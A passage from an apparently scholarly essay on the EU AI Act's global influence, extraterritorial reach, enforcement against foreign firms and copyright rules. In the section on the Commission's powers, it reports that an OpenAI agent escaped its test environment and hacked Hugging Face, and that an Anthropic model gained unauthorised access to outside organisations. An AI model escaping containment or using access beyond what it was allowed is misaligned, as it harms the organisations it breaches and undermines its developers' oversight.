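Experimentalism explains partial borrowing better than the Brussels effect does, but it is hard to test. Crum allows that it may lead countries to converge on rules that work, or to keep different ones where their circumstances differ, so either outcome would fit the theory. A better test is whether governments study one another's results and change their laws in response. The EU has few results to offer on high-risk systems until its rules for them apply. Cooperation has also been uneven. China signed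 the statement on AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### How other laws compare

The table compares the EU's Act with laws as legislatures first adopted them. It shows Brazil's bill as the Senate approved it in December 2024 and Canada's bill as the government introduced it in 2022.

| Law or bill | Risk tiers | Checks before sale or release | Banned uses | Maximum fine |
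|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mostly by the provider itself | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (2024) | "High-impact" systems | Risk review; outside certification optional | No | 30 million won (about €21,000) |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 | Excessive, high and lower risk | Assessments of risk and impact | Yes | 50 million reais per violation |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act (2025) | No | No | No | None |
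| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | "High-impact" systems | Firms assess and reduce risks | No list | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | High, medium and low risk | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Left to government decrees |
| Colorado, AI Act (2024) | "High-risk" systems | Impact assessments by deployers | No | $20,000 per violation |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | No, covers developers of frontier models | Safety framework and transparency report | No | $1 million per violation |

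Only some of these texts took effect. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's bill went to the lower house after the Senate vote. Colorado's legislature postponed its law in 2025, before it took effect. The South Korean and Californian laws took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's followed in March.

South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but is less strict. CEPA notes that it requires no third-party audit or lengthy technical file, and that officials do most of their work once a system is on the market. They can order a firm to fix a system, but the maximum fine is about €21,000. Under the EU's Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice, or €300 million for breaching the high-risk rules. The South Korean law also comes with tax breaks and research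 funds for the national AI industry.

Vietnam's law is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody will copy the Act's structure, because it combines risk tiers, prohibitions and checks on high-risk systems before use. Canada's bill had penalties similar in size to the Act's, but it never became law. California's law, unlike most of the others, targets the developers of the most advanced models, so it resembles the EU's rules on general-purpose models more than its rules on hiring or credit scoring.

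Other governments have avoided a general AI law. Switzerland plans to adapt its existing laws to the Council of Europe's convention, and the United Kingdom has relied on guidance for individual sectors. In the volume that Raue and colleagues edited, I-Ping Wang finds that China, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan concentrate on promoting AI and often guide industry through non-binding frameworks. Norway is adopting the Act because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members take on EU market rules by treaty, so its adoption is not a Brussels effect.

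### What would count as convergence

If convergence means copied text, the Act has had little influence on the United States, the largest AI power. Nizza (2025) compared European and American AI rules with language-processing software and found "structurally incommensurable legal grammars". Even similar wording may not show the Act's influence. Its definition of an AI system draws on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so a country that uses the same words may have taken them from there.

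Concepts converge much more. South Korea, Brazil, Vietnam and Colorado all impose stricter duties on systems they consider riskier. Almada thinks different wording can hide this agreement. Foreign courts may consult European judgments, and scholars trained in Europe may bring European legal ideas home. Musthafa and Arundhati find elements of the Act in policy documents of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

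It is hard to tell how much of this comes from Brussels. Risk regulation is older than the Act, and Kaminski has described the "policy baggage" that AI laws share because of that history. Still, the order of events suggests some European influence in Colorado, where legislators introduced their bill after the Commission's proposal and passed it before the Act was final. Almada also warns that shared concepts could produce a regulatory monoculture, in which many countries' laws would fail together if the technology outgrew those concepts.

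For people outside the EU, the most important measure of a Brussels effect is how firms behave. A job applicant in Seoul gains little from a law that calls a hiring system "high-impact" if the developer tests it no more carefully than before. A Brussels effect on firms' behavior remains unproven. To prove one, a researcher would need to find a firm that changed its practice because of an EU rule and applied the change abroad, where neither local law nor the firm's earlier policy required it. This is harder to do for the most advanced models because California's law now gives developers another reason to publish safety frameworks. For high-risk systems, the best evidence will come after December 2027, when companies that sell hiring software in both Europe and Asia will have to decide whether to test both versions to the same standard.

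## Whether the EU can bind firms abroad, and whether it should

The Brussels effect depends on firms following EU rules where no law requires them to. But the AI Act is also meant to bind some firms with no office in the EU, and critics question whether the EU can make those firms obey and whether it should try.

In *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, Kastlová (2024) explained to Europe's data protection authorities how a state's authority to make rules about a company differs from its power to enforce them. A state can pass a law about conduct abroad, but its officials may not act on another state's territory without that state's consent.

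### Which foreign firms the Act covers

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU. Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, adds providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The output rule applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

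The legal researcher Benedikt Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, calls the output rule novel and far-reaching. According to Recital 22 in the Act's preamble, lawmakers adopted the rule because they worried that a European company could send data abroad, have a contractor run it through an AI system there, and get the results back. A bank in Milan, for example, could have its loan applicants scored this way even though nobody had placed the scoring system on the EU market. Bartylla would treat the bank as using the output in the EU if supplying the system itself to the bank would have counted as placing it on that market.

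It is harder to say where a company uses the output when it runs the system abroad for its own purposes. Bartylla's example is a company that uses AI at its headquarters outside the EU to assess applicants for a job inside it. The system never enters the EU. One solution would be to apply the Act whenever the person at risk is in the EU, but Bartylla thinks this is usually the wrong test. He proposes three questions, in this order:

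1. Does the system control a physical environment? If so, the output is used only where that environment is. A system that regulates the temperature of a server farm in Canada would fall outside the output rule, even if European users depended on the servers.
2. Does another EU law cover the activity and address essentially similar risks? If so, the output is used in the EU only when that law applies to the case.
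3. If neither question gives an answer, where is the affected person? Bartylla would use this test for only a few systems, such as those that assist in arbitration.

In the hiring example, other EU law determines where the output is used. Anti-discrimination law regulates employment decisions and would normally cover a job in the EU, so the company is using the output in the EU. The Act then applies to both the employer, as a deployer, and the system's provider.

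If a woman in Lyon applied to the same company for a job in Chicago, the result would probably be different. She is in the EU, but its anti-discrimination law would not normally govern hiring in Chicago, and the GDPR might not apply if the company had not aimed its offer at people in Europe. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the rule more broadly in *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025), warning, without considering where the job is, that an American employer could face European authorities if its screening system rejected a European applicant.

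Bartylla would also limit the duties the Act places on providers. Suppose the employer bought its system from a Texas developer that has never sold anything in Europe. Most of the Act's duties would fall on the developer, even though the employer brought the output into the EU. Bartylla thinks this is disproportionate, and so contrary to Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the developer did everything reasonable to keep the output out of the EU, such as building warnings into the system. The employer would still have to meet a deployer's duties.

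Article 2 contains neither this exemption nor the three questions, so firms cannot rely on them until a court or regulator accepts them. According to Mayer Brown, the issue could reach the EU's Court of Justice if a company facing enforcement asks a national court to refer it, or if a trade association requests an exemption and challenges the refusal.

The rule is broad even when read carefully. In *AI and Private International Law*, law professor Dan Svantesson imagines a system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. If someone in the EU uses the software, the Act seems to apply to the system. The Act requires little or nothing of such a harmless product, but Svantesson finds the Act's reach hard to justify.

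In December 2026 the output rule matters mainly for the prohibitions and the transparency duties, because the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Another of Bartylla's examples is a dating app run from abroad that sorts its European users with a banned form of biometric categorisation. Such an app would already be breaking the law.

### Collecting fines abroad

Michał Czerniawski, who studies the enforcement of EU digital law, compares the AI Act with the GDPR in *Towards the Effective Extraterritorial Enforcement of the AI Act* (2024). Both laws define their territorial reach similarly. He approves of creating the AI Office and departing from the GDPR's system, in which the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads most cross-border cases. But he thinks lawmakers ignored the problem of enforcing the Act outside the EU, and that failing to enforce it there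 would damage the credibility of the European model. In *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025), he predicts that a company caught between conflicting laws will probably obey the one with the strongest and most credible enforcement.

The case of Clearview AI supports him. The American company has collected more than 60 billion images from the internet for a facial recognition database that it markets mainly to law enforcement. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million in all, according to a Reuters report that CertPro excerpts. Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines* reports that, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview has not paid these fines and the authorities "did not come up with a way to enforce" them.

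In October 2025 noyb took a different approach and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the company's executives could face personal liability, including jail. Czerniawski and Anamaria Stoia have also written about using criminal law to improve enforcement of the GDPR and the AI Act abroad. The complaint relies on an Austrian statute that makes some breaches of data protection law a crime, so a similar case under the AI Act would need a criminal provision that covered the breach.

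Kastlová explains why European authorities struggle to collect GDPR fines in the United States. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties, and no treaty or statute makes an exception for the GDPR. A judge could in theory recognise a fine out of comity, the respect one state shows for another's laws and interests. Kastlová knew of no case of a judge doing so for a foreign penalty. AI Act fines would probably meet the same obstacle, because they too punish firms rather than compensate victims.

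American regulators are unlikely to help the EU enforce the AI Act against American firms. The Federal Trade Commission has agreements on data protection with its Dutch and Irish counterparts, but cooperation is voluntary and covers only conduct that is illegal in both countries. Many of the Act's duties have no equivalent in American federal law.

Kastlová's conclusions concern companies with no office, representative or assets in the EU. If a company has European assets, authorities can seize them, although this may take years. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it is payable. But a large company that refused to pay after losing in court would risk its European business, whereas Clearview has no physical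 presence in the EU to lose.

### Market access and representatives

The EU can keep a product off its own market without a foreign court's help. That threat is serious for a company such as OpenAI or Google but means little to a firm that does not sell in Europe. The EU is therefore least able to enforce the Act against some of the providers that only the output rule covers.

The EU can often put pressure on a company with a presence in Europe instead. The bank in Milan must obey European banking and data protection law whatever its contractor does. The employer in Bartylla's example probably has an office or a subsidiary where the job is. Even if the developer in Texas ignores the authorities, they can act against these companies, which can then demand a compliant system or change supplier.

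Article 22 of the Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they make a high-risk system available on its market. Svantesson notes that a representative makes enforcement possible without foreign courts having to recognise EU judgments. But he thinks the requirement cannot work on a large scale. An Australian company has to pay for a representative while its Swedish competitor does not, and online trade would suffer if every country demanded one. A firm can also fail to appoint one. The Dutch data protection authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 under the GDPR for not having a representative, and then had to ask how it could collect the money in the United States.

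### The Commission's powers in use

The Commission's position is stronger with general-purpose models, because the largest developers sell in Europe and the AI Office supervises them directly. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had enforcement powers it can use against them, including the power to order a developer to reduce a model's risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

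Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He says the Office had been very cooperative until then. It now expects providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or met the code's standards another way.

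Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) explains that others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

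The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

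Both developers are American, but the legal dispute is over whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that this may put OpenAI's escaped model outside the Act, because OpenAI was still testing it internally. If so, the AI Office could punish OpenAI for careless handling of a model on the European market, but perhaps not for this incident. The office also could not withdraw the escaped model from sale, because OpenAI had not released it.

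Every known use of these powers up to early December 2026 has been a request for information. These requests show that the Office is willing to question American developers and to reject answers it finds inadequate. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a popular model, would be a much harder test.

### The case for restraint

Some critics think the EU should hold back even where it can enforce its law. Svantesson worries about companies that face many countries' rules at once. He calls it "hyper regulation" when the rules are so complex that a company cannot comply with them all and has a real risk of punishment under at least some.

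Yan Wang's objection is about unequal power. In *Do not go gentle into that good night*, Wang (2024) accepts that states need to protect their citizens from AI operated abroad, but warns that laws written to do this sometimes work as legal imperialism. Such laws are effective only if the country has a large and attractive market. If a small country copied Article 2 word for word, foreign developers could stop selling there and lose little revenue.

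A third concern is that EU rules override political choices made elsewhere. Americans may benefit if EU law makes their technology companies respect users' rights, but Bradford also asks whether this compromises their government's democratic right to decide whether and how to regulate those companies. In *The Territorial Reach of European Union Law*, Toni Marzal (2023) criticises scholars who want the EU to project its norms outwards in pursuit of global values. He prefers to see the EU as a bounded community with its own space of social relations.

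Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, supplied the main reply in 2014, before the Act existed. In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law*, she distinguished laws that bind people with no relevant connection to the EU's territory from "territorial extension", where a law applies because of such a connection but takes account of conduct abroad. In 2011, for example, the Court of Justice upheld an EU scheme that charged airlines for emissions on flights to and from European airports, including the part of the flight outside European airspace, but charged nothing to airlines that never landed in the EU.

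On this view, the AI Act sets a condition for entering the European market and does not govern the rest of the world. A developer can decline to sell in the EU, and its own government can still make whatever rules it likes for sales at home.

Ondrej Blažo (2025), in *The Mirage of Territoriality*, responds that conditions on market access increasingly have effects beyond the EU's borders. These effects are more serious when a firm can't sell a separate version of its product in the EU. A condition on hiring software leaves other countries' choices mostly intact, but a condition on a general-purpose model can change what people use everywhere. Scott's reply is therefore least convincing in practice for products that firms can't split by market, where the Brussels effect is strongest.

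The output rule is also hard to defend as a condition of market entry, because the developer in Texas never tried to enter the European market. Its customer's decision brought it under the Act. Bartylla's exemption would help by excluding developers that took reasonable steps to stay out of the EU.

### Copyright in models trained abroad

The Act's copyright rules raise the same dispute. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs that publishers and other rights holders can use to forbid commercial text and data mining of their work. Recital 106 extends this duty to models trained outside the EU, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

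Suppose a French newspaper opts out, and a developer copies its articles in a country where this is legal, then offers the finished model in the EU. Abbamonte describes the duty to respect the opt-out as a "market entry requirement", which is essentially Scott's reply applied to copyright.

João Pedro Quintais, of the University of Amsterdam, rejects this reading in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. A recital can explain a duty but cannot create one. Copyright is also territorial, so whether copying is legal depends on the law of the country where it takes place. Quintais finds it odd to punish the developer under the AI Act for failing to respect copyright when it broke no copyright law.

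The law professor Alexander Peukert has set out three possible solutions, which Quintais discusses:

| Solution | When must the developer respect the newspaper's opt-out? |
|---|---|
| Maximalist | Whenever it offers the model in the EU, wherever it did the copying |
| Intermediate | When it scraped the articles from a server in the EU |
| Minimalist | When the copying falls under EU copyright law by the ordinary territorial rules |

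Peukert proposed the intermediate solution. Quintais thinks the ordinary rules already lead to it, because scraping a server in Paris has a clear connection to the EU. Both approaches would leave a gap if an organisation other than the developer had collected the articles. Common Crawl, for instance, gathers web pages that developers use for training, but the Act's copyright duties do not bind it because it does not provide a general-purpose model.

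The comity objections apply differently here because the country where training takes place permits the copying but does not require it, so the developer can respect the opt-out without breaking that country's law. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, warns that conflicts would grow if other countries followed the EU, as Brazil has indicated it might. A single training run could then fall under several copyright laws with different requirements.

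The objection about political choice is stronger. A country may permit training on copyrighted works to attract AI companies. If developers must follow European opt-outs to sell in Europe, that permission is worth much less to them, because they want to sell the same model everywhere. But Rättzén also shows why the EU wants the rule. Without it, a developer could copy works wherever this is legal and then sell the model in countries where the same copying would infringe copyright.

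In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Noam Shemtov (2026) advises the United Kingdom not to adopt a similar rule. He argues that the EU's use of market access to export copyright standards has an uncertain legal basis and may fail, and that a British version would discourage investment.

Quintais prefers what he calls "voluntary extraterritoriality". The first draft of the code of practice, from November 2024, asked developers to respect EU copyright throughout a model's development, including when they obtained datasets from others. A company that agrees to this has less reason to complain that the EU is imposing its law abroad. The agreement is not entirely voluntary, however, since signing also earns the company easier treatment from the regulator. Quintais (2025) later wrote a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support from Meta and Google for the project.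 He wrote that uncertainty over whether developers could release lawfully trained foreign models in the EU was making it harder to develop and adopt AI there.

### American objections

The United States government has objected to the AI Act itself, but much of its pressure on the EU concerns other digital laws. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, went further in a study that year, calling the Act an "incursion on Americans' inalienable rights", according to Architecture and Governance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*.

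The countermeasures targeted European rules other than the AI Act. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations, and the White House singled out the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act for scrutiny. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other Europeans from the United States. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech, in a dispute connected with the Digital Services Act.

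A case about AI can fall under one of these other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, which offers the AI tool Grok, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, so an American reaction to the case would not be evidence of resistance to the AI Act.

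The wider conflict still affects what the EU can do with the AI Act. In *Digital sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) warn that the US government's combative stance could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion. The Commission would not need an American court's help to order the withdrawal of a leading American model, but it would have to weigh the order against the risk of tariffs on European exports unrelated to AI.
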